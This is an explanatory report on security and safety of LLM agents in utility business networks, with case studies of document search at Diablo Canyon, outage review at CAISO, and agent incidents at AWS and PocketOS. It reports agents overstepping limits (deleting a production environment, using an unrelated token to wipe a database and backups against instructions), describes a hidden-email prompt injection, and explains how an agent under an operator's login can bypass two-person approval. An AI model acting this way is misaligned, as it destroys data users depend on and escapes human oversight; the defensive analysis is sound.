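# Security and safety of AI agents in the business networks of critical infrastructure

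## Business networks in critical infrastructure and the AI agents that work in them

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and organisation behind essential services such as electricity, water, fuel and transport. The company or public body that runs such a service, called the operator, depends on two kinds of computer system. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment, with tasks such as starting pumps, opening valves and tripping circuit breakers. The business network handles office work, which at a utility includes email, billing, purchasing, personnel records and maintenance planning.

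Operators have begun to give part of that office work to LLM agents. An LLM agent is software in which a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses steps and carries them out through tools such as email, databases and scripts. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) described AI agents in May 2026 as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments". An agent in the business network handles records, schedules and permissions that the people who look after a pump rely on, so the agent's mistakes, or misuse of it, can affect the physical service even though it has no direct control over the pump.

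### From the pump to head office

Engineers place all these systems on a layered map called the Purdue model, which dates from the early 1990s and is named after Purdue University. According to *The Purdue Model*, Mathezer's introduction for the training organisation SANS, its purpose was to define good practice for the relationship between industrial control systems and business networks. A fictional water company can illustrate the map's six levels. The company runs several pumping stations, and at one of them a pump fills a hilltop reservoir.

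Level 0 contains the field devices, here the pump's motor and the sensors that measure pressure and vibration. At level 1, a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, starts the pump when the reservoir runs low and stops it when the pressure gets too high. Level 2 is for supervising a single process, here through screens on which control-room staff watch this one station and can override its controller. Level 3 covers the whole site or region. Its alarm servers collect warnings from every station, and its historian, a database, stores years of pressure and flow readings.

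Above that, Levels 4 and 5 make up the business network. Level 4 is the local site's office, with the workstations, file servers and printers that a maintenance planner uses. Level 5 is head office. Mathezer lists email, customer records, personnel systems and document management there, along with the security operations centre, the team and tools that watch the organisation's networks for attacks and respond to them. *Controlling network access to ICS systems* (Santander Pelaez, 2023) adds the corporate billing system.

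Mathezer points out that devices at the lower levels have more access to the critical process but fewer security features of their own, so they depend on the network around them for protection. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its 2023 guide to OT security that many sensors and actuators cannot prove their identity, and an intruder who reaches them may be able to replay or fake their readings. Business networks normally allow internet access, email and remote access, while OT networks typically allow none of them.

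Operators once dealt with this contrast by keeping few connections between the two sides, or none at all, which is called an air gap. Air gaps are now rare. Office staff want plant readings for billing, trend analysis and optimisation, so operators connect levels 3 and 4 through a buffer called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), with firewalls that control the traffic. The original Purdue model had no DMZ, and its creators never intended the model as a security design. Practitioners added the DMZ later because the boundary between levels 3 and 4 was the obvious place for it.

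*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes how the buffer should work. At the water company, the historian at level 3 would send a copy of its readings through a one-way link to a second historian in the buffer zone. The planner's software at level 4 would query the copy, so no request from the office would reach the original. An outside engineer working on the control system would connect to an intermediary machine in the buffer zone, which relays and monitors the session. NIST also advises operators to set firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a level 4 computer cannot contact level 2, 1 or 0 directly. An operator who wants more certainty than firewall settings give can install a data diode, which is hardware that passes data in only one direction.

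Real installations do not always look like this. In 2023 Santander Pelaez searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 499 control screens open to anyone, almost half of them through a remote-viewing program that required no password. The same search found 25,234 devices that use Modbus, an industrial protocol.

Practitioners also dispute whether the Purdue model still applies. At an industry conference in 2019, Brad Hegrat argued that the convergence of office and plant networks had made it obsolete. Joel Langill agreed that it was probably obsolete as a network architecture, but defended it as a description of how the components should fit together in layers. Mathezer sees merit in both positions and keeps the model because it sorts systems by function, which does not change when a system moves to the cloud. Sorting by function is the useful approach for LLM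 agents, since an AI service on a vendor's remote servers still belongs at level 4 or 5 if its job is to plan a utility's maintenance.

### Where AI sits on the map

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by nine security agencies from seven countries in December 2025, describes what AI does or could do at each level. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing. The paper distinguishes between predictive models and large language models. A predictive model learns from past readings to forecast a value or flag an anomaly, for instance by predicting that a bearing will probably fail within a month. A large language model takes in and generates text. According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5,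 "potentially on data exported from the OT network".

| Purdue level | Main kind of AI | Uses that CISA and ASD's ACSC list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Predictive models | Devices supply data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small, pre-trained predictive models | Local anomaly detection, load balancing, maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Predictive models | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to staff |
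| 3: site-wide supervisory | Predictive models | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations that support staff decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and AI agents, among others | Workflow optimisation; joint analysis of OT and IT data to measure operations, detect threats and set priorities for protection |

The agencies' table is a guide to where AI belongs, but it doesn't show how many operators have installed it, because it mixes established uses with potential ones and counts neither. The division has some technical basis. Control systems have strict timing requirements that an AI system may miss, while a delay of a few seconds does little damage at a planner's desk. The agencies also all but rule out language models for safety decisions in OT because these models can fabricate answers.

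Workflow optimisation covers the office processes that touch engineering, such as turning a fault report into a maintenance job. In joint analysis, software compares plant readings with records from the business network's ordinary information technology (IT). A login at an odd hour and an unexplained change in pump speed may mean much more together than separately. The agencies also place autonomous defence of OT and IT systems at levels 4 and 5. Unlike the other uses, this one can affect the levels below, because a defensive program in the business network might cut off a machine or a connection that the plant needs.

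### One work order, from request to dispatch

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) lists the parts of an LLM-based agent as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Inside a company, what an agent does also depends on its account's permissions and the trigger that starts it. An ordinary maintenance job involves all of these.

At the water company, the job starts when a technician emails the maintenance inbox to report that pump 3 is rattling again. The email's arrival is the trigger, which starts the agent automatically. A web form, a set time of day or an alert from another program could also be the trigger. The agent's software combines the email, standing instructions from the company's staff and a list of available tools into a text for the model. The model's output is a proposed step, in this case a request to look up pump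 3 in the asset register. The model has no direct connection to the register, so ordinary program code sends the query, receives the answer and adds it to the text. The model then generates the next step from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the job is finished.

On the second pass, the agent queries the copy of the historian in the buffer zone, which shows nine days of rising vibration. It then searches its memory, a store of notes from earlier jobs, and retrieves one from March, which records that the same bearing failed and the supplier took two weeks to deliver a replacement. The stock database lists one bearing on the shelf, and the crew calendar has a gap on Thursday. The model now writes the work order, with the fault, the part, the crew and the maintenance manual's steps for isolating the pump. A planning workflow determines whether the planner has to approve the order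 or the agent can dispatch routine jobs unaided. Either way, a final tool call sends the order to the crew's tablets.

The agent logs in to the register, the stock database and the calendar with an account, and on every call the system checks what that account is allowed to do. For example, the account might have permission to read the register and create a work order, but not to approve a purchase. The model can propose any action in its text, but only actions that the account's permissions allow can take effect.

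Older automation would handle such a job with a playbook, a fixed and reviewed sequence of steps that software runs the same way each time. An agent can handle a badly spelt email in which the technician left out the pump's number, where a playbook would probably stop. But the agent is less predictable, because engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note. The same email sent twice could therefore lead to two different orders.

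This job followed the rules of the buffer zone, since every query stayed on the office side of the boundary or went to the copied data. But on Thursday a crew will drive to the pumping station and switch off a pump based on text that a language model wrote, and no firewall inspects instructions that reach the equipment through a crew.

### How an office failure becomes a physical one

CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" only for functional safety, the physical kind that is at stake wherever a system controls equipment that can hurt people or damage property, whereas writers on AI often use the word for any kind of harmful behaviour by a model. The agencies use "security" for the protection of information and information systems, which covers confidentiality, integrity (nobody improperly alters or destroys the data) and availability. If a thief copies the water company's network diagrams, that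 is a security failure even though nobody is hurt. A safety failure can happen without an attacker, for example when a faulty sensor leads the controller to burst a water main.

The two are connected, partly through the precautions that engineers take. A failsafe switches a failing system to a safe state or to manual work, and NIST mentions the loss of network communications as a possible trigger. Such a precaution protects people and equipment but can interrupt the service. Staff can also interrupt the service by hand, for the same protection, when they no longer trust the information on their computers.

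In May 2021, an attack on its business network led Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel consumed on the US East Coast, to shut down its pipeline. No AI was involved. Chief executive Joseph Blount told a House committee in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) that an employee found a ransom note on a machine in the business network just before 5 a.m. on 7 May. A control-centre supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were shut. Blount believed the criminals had got in through an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using. They had encrypted the company's office systems to extort a payment. *DarkSide Ransomware* (CISA and FBI, 2021) reported no indication that the attackers had moved into operational technology (OT). But staff could not know that at dawn, and their uncertainty was enough to stop the fuel.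 Blount conceded in a Senate hearing, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, that they probably did not know for days. He also maintained, as Hulsey (2021) reported, that the company had not shut the pipeline simply because it could no longer bill for the fuel, which leaves open whether billing was part of the reason. Pipelines began returning to service on the evening of 12 May. By then motorists were panic-buying, and *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (Axios, 2023) counted emergency declarations in Washington, D.C. and 17 states.

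### Error, manipulation and excess access

An LLM agent brings new sources of trouble to that network, including errors that need no attacker. Language models hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements, so the water company's agent might name an isolation valve that does not exist or, worse, one on a different pipe. It might also misread a genuine record and send the crew to pump 3 at the wrong station. An output check, which tests an agent's output or proposed action before it takes effect, can catch some of these errors if the operator has set expected bounds (the limits within which an output counts as acceptable) in advance.

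Someone can also manipulate the agent through prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and data in the same stream of text, so it may treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The maintenance inbox takes mail from suppliers and strangers as well as technicians. A message about an overdue invoice could contain a line, perhaps in white text on a white background, that directs the agent to forward the pumping station's drawings to an outside address. If the agent does so, it is a confused deputy, a trusted program that acts on behalf of someone with fewer permissions, in this case a sender who isn't allowed to open the drawings.

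The remaining danger is an agent with more access than its task needs. The principle of least privilege guards against this by giving a user or program only the permissions its task requires. If staff in a hurry connect the agent through a senior manager's account that opens the entire document store, a contractor who asks for the pump manual may also receive the network diagrams, even though the model has invented nothing and nobody has planted an instruction. CISA and ASD's ACSC count network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams among the data that stay valuable to attackers for a long time. Excess access also makes the other two failures more harmful. If the agent can only draft work orders, a hallucinated valve or a forged email produces a bad draft for the planner to find, but if the agent can dispatch crews, place purchases and change other people's permissions, the error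 takes effect before the planner sees it.

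## Document search at a nuclear plant and outage reports at a grid operator

The water company's agent could send a crew to a pump, but many useful office tasks require much less authority. Some LLM systems only read. They search records and write answers or summaries for staff, and nothing else changes until a person acts. Others can alter a record, start a process or send an instruction themselves. Security agents differ in the same way, since some only report an intruder and others can also cut off a machine. The safety of a system that only reads, like that of an agent that can only draft work orders, depends on how well the person who receives its output checks it.

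Two systems in California are used to read documents. One searches documents at a nuclear plant, and the other helps a grid operator review reports of equipment going out of service.

### Neutron Enterprise at Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is California's only working nuclear plant and supplies about 8% of the state's electricity. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), was preparing to close it until the state decided in 2022 to keep it open. Staff then had to assemble a licence application of about 3,000 pages quickly. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, a problem with a single valve led to a six-month investigation that pulled staff away from their regular work. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at the plant, estimates that employees spend around 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, which is roughly the working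 time of seven or eight full-time staff.

In November 2024, PG&E announced plans to install Neutron Enterprise, a search tool from a local start-up called Atomic Canyon. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), PG&E bought eight high-end Nvidia processors to run the software at the plant, without cloud access, so that sensitive documents would not leave the site. The first users could search only public records of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025. In Reuters' *California’s only nuclear plant to use AI*, Zawalick said the plant had about 9,000 procedures and 9 million documents, while Oak Ridge puts the total at about 2 billion pages.

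Neutron searches by meaning. Character recognition first turns scanned pages into text. An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When an engineer types a question, the software converts it the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest. A language model can then write a short answer from those passages. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The commercial models the team tried handled nuclear jargon poorly, so Atomic Canyon used a supercomputer at Oak Ridge to train its own embedding models on about 53 million pages of NRC records. Richard Klafter, its head of engineering, said the company started with retrieval because a language model hallucinates when it receives the wrong content.

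Neutron can write summaries, but it doesn't change the source documents. If a summary gives the wrong pressure limit, a worker who opens the procedure will still find the right one. PG&E relies on its staff to make that check. They have used Neutron regularly since August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026). Richard McWhorter, a consultant to that state-appointed committee, watched a demonstration in December 2025 and relayed PG&E's assurance that people make the decisions and confirm that Neutron's results are appropriate and correct. McWhorter saw no significant safety concern but advised the committee to review the plant's AI plans frequently. The assurance is PG&E's own and came without an error rate or a count of how often staff open the original documents.

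Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, considers document search low-risk because a worker whose search fails can go back to the old databases and paper files. But the worker has to notice the failure. Suppose an engineer asks for the history of a valve, and Neutron returns eleven relevant reports but misses a twelfth, a scanned handwritten note warning that the usual procedure damages a seal. The eleven reports look like a complete answer, so the engineer has no reason to search the old databases and files. Checking the summaries against the original reports wouldn't reveal the missing note, because all eleven summaries are accurate.

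The evidence of a benefit is weak. Zawalick's 15,000 hours is an estimate of the time staff spend searching, not of the time Neutron saves. Zawalick also told Oak Ridge that productivity had risen "in certain areas" and that the return on the time invested was very high, but gave no figures. To measure the benefit, PG&E would have to time comparable searches with and without the tool and count what each search missed.

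Neutron may eventually be used for more than reading documents. Lauderdale told The Markup that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant at present, but executives at both companies told Utility Dive in 2024 that the software could eventually play a more direct role in plant construction and operations. Jordan Tyman, who oversees the project at Diablo Canyon, wants to use it next for developing procedures, training and assessments. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society doubted from the start that generative AI at the plant would stop at one kind of task. Using Neutron to develop procedures would be a serious extension, because an approved procedure becomes a source document for later searches. If an engineer approves a draft that contains a mistake, those searches will return the mistake as an official instruction with an accurate citation.

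In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that an assistant called NIVA was available to commercial nuclear plants across North America that belong to three industry organisations. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA runs on the Neutron platform and searches records from the whole industry, including operating experience from other plants, while Neutron connects to a station's own procedures and maintenance history. NIVA's answers cite the source records, and these citations make false statements easier to catch but don't show whether the search missed a record. The company plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant by the end of 2026, which would bring the software closer to repair decisions.

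### Genie at California's grid operator

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) balances supply and demand on the grid for about 80% of California and parts of Nevada. Companies that own power lines and generators send it requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance and reports of unexpected failures. CAISO receives hundreds of these outage reports a day, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Staff read each one, look up past records, enter the relevant figures into CAISO's grid software and calculate the effect on the grid. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by CAISO staff members Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, compares the work to airport security, because staff must verify every entry and even one error can have serious consequences. The entries feed into reliability studies and the electricity market,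 so a mistake in one entry can affect both.

Genie is meant to speed up this review. Its maker, Open Access Technology International (OATI), already supplied CAISO with other software and interviewed more than 200 CAISO staff about their work before building Genie. The tool reads outage requests with their free-form notes, past outage records, operating procedures and public price data. One agent looks for important terms, using CAISO's dictionary, and flags possible discrepancies. Another finds similar past outages by equipment, location and procedure, and a third compiles nightly summaries. Staff can also type a question, such as which requests might limit a given transmission route tomorrow, and get an answer that cites the requests and procedures it is based on.

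Genie produces flags, summaries and recommendations. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe all of these as advisory and say that operators make the final decision. Under the arrangement CAISO describes, people still manage the outages, and Genie helps them read the outage reports. OATI's vice president Abhimanyu Thakur made a bigger claim, telling Latitude Media that Genie would make California the first state to actively manage power outages with AI.

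The models run in OATI's data centres, where CAISO already kept its outage data. OATI says no data leaves that network. This avoids sending records to another company, but CAISO has to rely on OATI's security for the AI as well as the data, whereas PG&E keeps Neutron on its own site.

OATI divided the work among several agents partly so that testers could check each task separately. Its engineers wrote artificial test cases, and in July 2025 CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time. The next steps were to test them in parallel and then build them into the outage management application, with December 2025 as the target. Separate tests can miss errors that pass from one agent to another. For example, a nightly summary might leave out an outage because the agent that extracts key terms failed to flag it.

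CAISO chose review time as its first measure of success. In July 2025 it was still working out how long an operator takes to review an outage without Genie, so it had no baseline for measuring time saved. CAISO's account, whose figures run to July 2025, describes the tool as a prototype and says its benefits depend on meeting performance targets. Neither that account nor Latitude Media's shows whether the December integration went ahead, so the public evidence supports calling Genie only a pilot.

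### How a wrong return date could reach the grid

Suppose that in spring, one of the two seasons when maintenance requests peak, a transmission company asks to take a line out of service from Monday 5 May to Friday 9 May. A planner adds in the notes that the contractor needs the weekend and the line will be back on Monday 12 May. Genie should flag the mismatch between the form and the note. But the note also mentions a second line, and the model wrongly links the later date to that line, so Genie doesn't flag the mismatch.

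An operator who reads the whole note will catch the error. But Thakur's example of a day's work is 200 outages to evaluate, and Genie saves time by letting people read less. An operator who has come to trust the flags will probably spend less time on a request that has none. If the operator accepts this request, CAISO's system will show the line back in service on the Saturday.

A second company now asks to take a parallel line out of service that same Saturday. CAISO's engineers run a simulation, which shows that the first line can carry the extra power. The simulation is sound except that it uses the wrong date for the first line's outage, so running it again gives the same wrong result. The electricity market also plans Saturday's power flows on the assumption that the first line will be in service.

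On Saturday morning, the control room's live readings show that the first line is still dead. The most likely result is a costly nuisance, in which operators refuse to release the second line, its crew goes home and more expensive generators have to run. If the second crew has already started work, the grid has less spare capacity than planned. A storm that brings down a third line could then force operators to cut off customers. That would take several failures in a row, and operators have a good chance of catching the problem in the live readings before it gets that far.

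Ordinary code could catch the mistake much earlier by picking out every date in the note and requiring the operator to confirm any that differ from the form. The check wouldn't depend on identifying which line the planner meant, so it wouldn't repeat the model's error.

### Agents that change customer accounts

If Genie could approve outage requests on its own, the wrong date would take effect without an operator seeing it. Some utilities have started to give agents this kind of authority over customer accounts, where a single mistake usually matters less. Kraken, whose software handles billing, metering and customer service for utilities, has more than 90 million accounts on its platform. In June 2026, Kraken (2026) launched customer-service agents developed with the AI company Sierra. These agents can look up a customer's account, energy use and prices, and then trigger defined workflows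 to resolve the customer's request.

Kraken claims that an unnamed major energy utility began using the agents four weeks after the project started and that they now cover 1.3 million accounts. The number of accounts does not show how many customers have dealt with an agent, how many requests the agents completed or how many they got wrong. Kraken also advertises up to 40% greater efficiency, but for its whole platform, not just the agents.

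The defined workflows are a safeguard. As with playbooks, the agent selects a workflow and fills in the details, and fixed code carries out the steps. When a customer moves house, for instance, the agent might supply an account number and a moving date, and the code would close the account and produce a final bill. The code could reject an impossible date or a tariff that the customer isn't entitled to. But if the agent chose the account of the flat next door, the code would treat closing it as a valid transaction, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the neighbour receives a final bill. Because members of the public write to such an agent, someone could also pose as another customer and try to use it as a confused deputy.

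In a companion release, Kraken (2026) says it is gradually opening this access to agents built by others. The gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and link outside agents to Kraken's data, workflows and actions. Kraken describes the gateways as secure and governed but does not explain how a utility would set an agent's permissions. Those permissions matter because Kraken's system handles metering, financial and operational processes as well as customer service, and an agent that answers questions about bills needs access to very little of it.

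### How many utilities use such systems

The consultancy Deloitte surveyed one respondent from each of 60 investor-owned US electric utilities in April 2026. All 60 utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, such as predictive models. 68% were doing so with generative AI and 38% with agentic AI, which Deloitte defined as autonomous systems that plan, reason and carry out tasks with minimal human direction. Neutron would presumably count as generative AI. A utility with a tool like Genie, whose agents only advise, could reasonably have answered yes or no to using agentic AI.

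The survey supports the conclusion that many large American utilities are at least trying these systems, but it is a much weaker measure of how widely they use them. Deloitte combined pilots with deployments, so a utility with one small trial counts the same as one with agents in every department. The 38% amounts to about 23 companies, and even in a random sample of this size, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The survey was about resilience, meaning preparation for dangers such as storms and wildfires, so the person who answered for a company may have known little about agents in its billing or purchasing departments. It did not cover publicly owned utilities or water companies. Deloitte also has a commercial interest, since the article urges utilities to invest in AI-based mapping and one of its authors leads the US geospatial business of Deloitte's consulting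 arm.

The survey results also don't distinguish agents that only read information from agents that can take action. The 38% could include both a utility whose agent summarises storm reports and one whose agent dispatches repair crews. An inventory like the one New York's regulator has ordered from the state's utilities could show the difference if it recorded what each system can change.

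## The Amazon Web Services outage of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power and software to other organisations. In July 2025 Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent that can write programs and change live systems. Managers set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked how many employees adopted it, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). In December 2025, a service that Kiro was working on went down.

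The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts their version. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and other components that the service runs on. Engineers often do this to a test system because building a fresh copy can be quicker than finding a fault. On a production system, the live one that customers rely on, the service stays off until the rebuild finishes, and in this case the interruption lasted 13 hours.

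The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. A senior AWS employee knew of at least two production outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". The other outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools.

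In a published rebuttal, Amazon accepted that there had been an outage but blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation before acting unless users change the setting. In its public statement, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length, deny the deletion or explain what the engineers wanted Kiro to fix.

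Amazon also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is about which division had the incident.

### User error or a foreseeable AI failure

Amazon argued that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same outage. Two earlier AWS outages, both far more damaging than the one involving Kiro, support this. *Here’s Why Amazon’s Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) reported that a typo had disrupted an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia and the services of numerous companies. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that hit Snapchat and Venmo, among others.

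The controls that would have prevented the December outage work on people as well as AI agents. If the engineer's account had lacked permission to delete a production environment, Kiro's command would have failed, and so would the same command typed by hand. A colleague asked to approve the change would probably have stopped it if the request had made clear that Kiro was about to delete a live system. AWS could also have locked the environment so that no one could delete it without first removing the lock in a separate step.

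But the AI probably made the outage more likely. An engineer with too much access would know that customers were using the system and would rarely try to fix a fault by deleting all of it. The excess permission might have done no harm for years because the engineer's judgement made up for the missing control. Once Kiro inherited the permission, safety depended on the agent's judgement instead. As the AWS employee said, trouble was foreseeable to anyone who knew that agents had their operators' permissions and needed no second approval. Martin Neale, who runs the company ICS.AI, told LeadDev that a coding agent without meaningful oversight is "a high-speed contributor that can replicate mistakes at scale".

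Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing whether they are would require knowing how many production changes agents and engineers each made, and what share of each group's changes caused outages. Amazon's statement includes neither figure, and two incidents are too few to estimate a rate.

Kiro's request for authorisation is a weaker safeguard than a colleague's approval because, even when it is turned on, the person who answers it is the one who gave Kiro the job and wants it finished. It is unclear from the accounts whether the engineers had turned the request off or had approved the deletion.

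Most plausibly, AWS had an access-control failure, and giving an agent that access made the failure much more dangerous. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff additional training. These measures fit Amazon's explanation, since they apply whether or not an AI is involved. They also support the employees' complaint, because an engineer with an agent had been able to change a live system without a colleague's review.

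### How an agent can escape a two-person rule

Suppose the water company requires two people to agree to any change in its live billing database. An administrator submits the change to a deployment program, a colleague approves it, and the program carries it out. But the administrator's account can also change the database directly, in case something breaks overnight. By custom, nobody uses this direct access on an ordinary day, but nothing else prevents it.

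The administrator now asks an agent to fix a billing fault. The agent runs under the administrator's login, so the database can't distinguish its commands from the administrator's. If the agent sends a command by the direct route, the database accepts it. The deployment program never receives a request, so the colleague isn't asked to approve the command.

Giving the agent its own account closes this gap only if the company also changes who may approve the agent's work. Otherwise the administrator who assigned the task could approve the agent's change, and only one person would have looked at it even though the log would show two accounts.

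To enforce the rule, the company would have to give the agent fewer permissions than its operator and require approval for changes from someone who did not set the task. The database itself would have to reject any change without this approval, however it was submitted. Some designs also separate the program that proposes a change from the one that executes it.

Peer review also takes time from people who understand the system. Corey Quinn (2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*), a consultant on AWS bills, objects that Amazon's remedy needs the very staff it has been laying off by the thousands. An Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*) that people were relying on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". If reviewers approve changes without reading them, a second approval delays the change but adds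 very little protection.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted production data at PocketOS, which makes software that small car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The firms needed the data, and it was still missing when PocketOS's founder wrote a post describing the deletion (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

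The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it encountered a mismatch in the login details. The agent set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent deleted the production database, and apparently its backups too, with a single command that took nine seconds.

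The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). A Railway employee explained that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and that the deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

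Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens with narrower access were available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which to pick. By both accounts, this token gave far more access than managing domains required.

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion, but only on its website, where users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Deletions through the API, which other programs use, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

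The AI's role matters more here than in the Kiro outage. A person asked to repair a test system would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a password and use it to delete a volume without checking its contents. Abdelwahab similarly argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift. Railway benefits from an explanation that blames the agent, but it also changed its own product.

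The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Crane had not asked for any deletion. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent produced a text that listed the rules it had broken and attributed the deletion to a guess that only the test system would be affected. This text is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a plausible explanation without a reliable record of how it arrived at an action. The deletion strongly suggests that written instructions cannot replace access controls. A token limited to domains would have blocked the command regardless of what the model generated.

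Nolan describes a similar accident. The agent Claude Code was supposed to remove duplicates, but because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, it deleted a live website and its database. The engineer, Alexey Grigorev, recovered the data with help from AWS and admitted he had relied too much on the agent.

### Amazon's retail outages and the outdated wiki

An agent can also contribute to an outage without changing anything itself. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. NDTV summarised internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, that describe two of them. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. The documents attributed this partly to Amazon's AI tool Q. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million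 orders in an outage after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the documents and Amazon's reply are both accurate, that incident was the outage of 2 March, and the much larger outage three days later did not involve AI.

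The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, and the second left this out. Amazon may have removed an error or an embarrassing fact, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

Tighter permissions for the AI tool would not have prevented the wiki incident, because the engineer made the change. As with document search at Diablo Canyon, safety depended on a person checking the tool's answer. The tool could have shown the wiki page's age, and a colleague who knew the system might have spotted the bad advice. Amazon could also have limited the damage by trying the change on a small part of the site first. It acknowledged that its systems had allowed the error to have a "broader impact than it should have".

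Amazon updated its internal guidance. According to the Business Insider documents, senior vice president Dave Treadwell also ordered a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change and have two people review it. The Financial Times had reported a narrower rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (*'Proceed with caution'*, 2026). The denial is consistent with the reset if the reset applies to all changes, with or without AI.

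### The same mistakes at a utility

These incidents involved accounts, tokens and backups, which a utility's business network also has. However, none of these companies runs pumps or power lines. Cost Explorer displays spending, and a shopper whose order fails can usually place it again. The incidents therefore provide no direct evidence of how often an agent's mistake would interrupt a physical service.

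A contractor's agent, working on a test copy of the water company's maintenance system, could find an old token and use it to delete the live system. The pumps would keep running, because their controllers don't need the office database. But Thursday's crew would have no work order, and the planner couldn't look up which valves another crew had closed the day before. Staff could rebuild some of the records from paper permits and the crews' tablets, much as Crane did from payment records. They might also spend the first hour unsure whether an intruder had deleted the system and could reach the pumps. Colonial Pipeline's staff knew from the ransom note that they were under attack, but shut down the pipeline without knowing whether the attackers had reached the OT.

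The water company could reduce this risk by keeping backups under a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach, and by delaying deletions as Railway now does. Neither measure can undo physical effects. Once a crew has switched off a pump, restoring the old work order won't refill the reservoir. A person therefore has to check the agent's proposals for such actions before they take effect.

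A utility also can't copy Amazon's two-reviewer rule everywhere. If an intruder is using a stolen account at night, waiting for a second approval could let the attack spread, and a small water company may have only one qualified person on call. The company could let that person act alone in an emergency, through a separate login that no agent can use, and have a colleague review the work the next morning.

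## Hidden instructions in email: the EchoLeak flaw and tests of email agents

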